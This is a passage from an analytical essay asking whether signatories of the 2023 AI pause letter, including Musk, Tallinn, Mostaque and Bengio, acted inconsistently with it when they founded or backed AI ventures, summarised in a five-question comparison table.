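This follows from what he said in 2023. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* lists his recommendations from that spring, which included more safety research and a ban on AI systems that pursue goals in the real world. He has also kept asking for rules, and in October 2025 he signed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence, as did many of LawZero's contributors.

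LawZero could still do harm. Bengio said at its launch that a guard has to be at least as intelligent as the agent it watches, so a laboratory that wants to guard frontier agents may eventually have to train something close to a frontier model. Critics could then object, as they do to every laboratory founded for safety, that its research helps everybody else build faster. The research it had announced in 2025 was far from training such a model, and was the kind that the signatories wanted laboratories to take up.

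### The rest of the list

The early copy of the list has 1,341 entries. Musk is the only xAI co-founder on it, and no other name stands out as a later founder of a frontier AI lab. The list later grew much longer, so other founders could have signed after that copy was made. Many of the early signatories were graduate students, and some have probably since joined the companies they asked to pause.

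Igor Babuschkin, whom Musk approached in February 2023 to lead the new laboratory, signed a different warning. The Center for AI Safety lists him as "Co-Founder, xAI" under its one-sentence statement of May 2023 that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. xAI was not announced until July, so either he signed after May or somebody updated his entry. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also signed. The statement contained no call for laboratories to stop, which is presumably why the heads of the leading ones could sign it. Babuschkin left xAI in August 2025 to start a fund to back AI safety research, an idea he traced to a dinner with Max Tegmark.

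Some people who signed the pause letter worked at the laboratories it asked to pause, and gave their employers' names when they signed. Career Settler lists Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar as research scientists at DeepMind. It also lists several engineers at Microsoft.

The affiliations on the list are less useful for judging Musk than they look. His entry left out X.AI, but Tallinn's also left out Anthropic and DeepMind, while mentioning Skype and two non-profits. Hogarth's mentioned only the *State of AI Report*. Craig Peters signed as head of Getty Images, which was then suing Mostaque's company, Stability AI, over copyright, but the page did not mention the lawsuit. The copy also contains plain mistakes. For example, it gives one man the same description, "Retired Senator", as the former US senator Timothy Wirth.

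FLI evidently published short labels, not declarations of interest, so the absence of xAI from Musk's entry is weaker evidence of concealment than it would be in a register of interests. The other omissions were less misleading, though. Anthropic had announced Tallinn's backing two years earlier, so anyone who looked him up in March 2023 could quickly learn of it, whereas Musk's new company was much harder to find.

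### Five questions

| Signatory and venture | Did the work begin before signing? | Was it within the letter's scope? | Was it public at the time? | Did he give a reason for any change? | Did he go on seeking rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, xAI | Yes, by weeks | Not during the six months; Grok-2 passed GPT-4's compute in 2024 | Partly: press reports of recruiting, but an unnoticed filing | Not for founding xAI; in 2026, for no longer wanting a halt | Yes until 2024, less clearly since |
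| Mostaque, Stability AI | Yes, though StableLM came out afterwards | No: under 0.2% of GPT-4's compute | Yes | For resigning: concentration of power | A few, with little hope of them |
| Tallinn, stake in Anthropic | Yes, in 2021 | Not the investment itself; Claude 2 was below GPT-4 | Yes, though not on the list | No clear change; he described a dilemma | Yes |
| Hogarth, AI investments and the taskforce | Investments yes, taskforce no | No | Yes, though not on the list | Little on record | Yes, from inside government |
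| Leahy, Conjecture | Yes, in 2022 | No | Yes | Little on record | Yes, as a campaigner |
| Bengio, LawZero | No, two years after | No: safety research on non-agentic AI | Yes | Yes: faster progress than he expected | Yes |

People object to Musk's founding of xAI because of what the company set out to do. Timing is a poor guide to blame. If the fault were asking for a pause and then founding a laboratory, Bengio would be the clearest offender of the six and Musk would be cleared on a technicality, because he founded his company before asking for the pause. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. The order of events matters mainly because it rules out some explanations of Musk's motives.

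The six also can't be distinguished by whether they kept to the letter's terms, since none of them ran a company that trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 during the proposed pause. The signatories had asked for a pause narrow enough that people with very different plans could all keep to it.

The signatories generally did not think that building AI was shameful. Many of those who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec sympathised with the developers and blamed competition for the haste. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had once spent a year at OpenAI, attributed it to "market and evolutionary forces". Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said that the companies weren't trying to destroy the world but didn't trust one another to stop. On that view, a new laboratory is worrying because it gives the others one more competitor to distrust.

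The comparison with Musk therefore depends on the kind of work each signatory did. StableLM was too small to put pressure on OpenAI, Conjecture and LawZero concentrated on safety, and Hogarth's taskforce had nothing to sell. xAI was also small in 2023, but Musk founded it with the stated aim of overtaking the leaders. Of these six cases, only Tallinn's investment in Anthropic similarly helped add a competitor at the frontier. It may well have intensified the race more than xAI did, since Anthropic was further ahead in 2023 and Musk admitted in 2026 that it had overtaken xAI.

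Tallinn's case is a good reason to treat harm and hypocrisy as separate questions. His money may have done more to speed up AI than anything Musk did in the year of the letter, but he is harder to accuse of pretence, because Anthropic had announced his role and he discussed the conflict without being cross-examined. A critic can think he made a serious mistake and still believe he was candid about it. With Musk, there is doubt both about whether his laboratory would help and about whether he was candid.

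Mostaque's openness about what he was doing only partly excuses him. It let people discount his signature if they wanted to, but it did not make his downloadable models safer.

These cases are also relevant to Musk's remark that one could only be a spectator or a participant. Hogarth went into government, Leahy into campaigning and Bengio into safety research, and Tallinn helped to pay for some of this work. None of them got a joint pause, so Musk could reply that they had been spectators. But Hogarth helped to set up the British institute, which has examined frontier models from several companies. This provided some of the outside scrutiny the signatories wanted without adding a competitor.

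These five are not a fair sample of the signatories, because they are famous and most became better known for caution after they signed. Someone who signed in March 2023 and quietly joined a frontier lab that summer would be a closer match for Musk, but nobody would have written about it.
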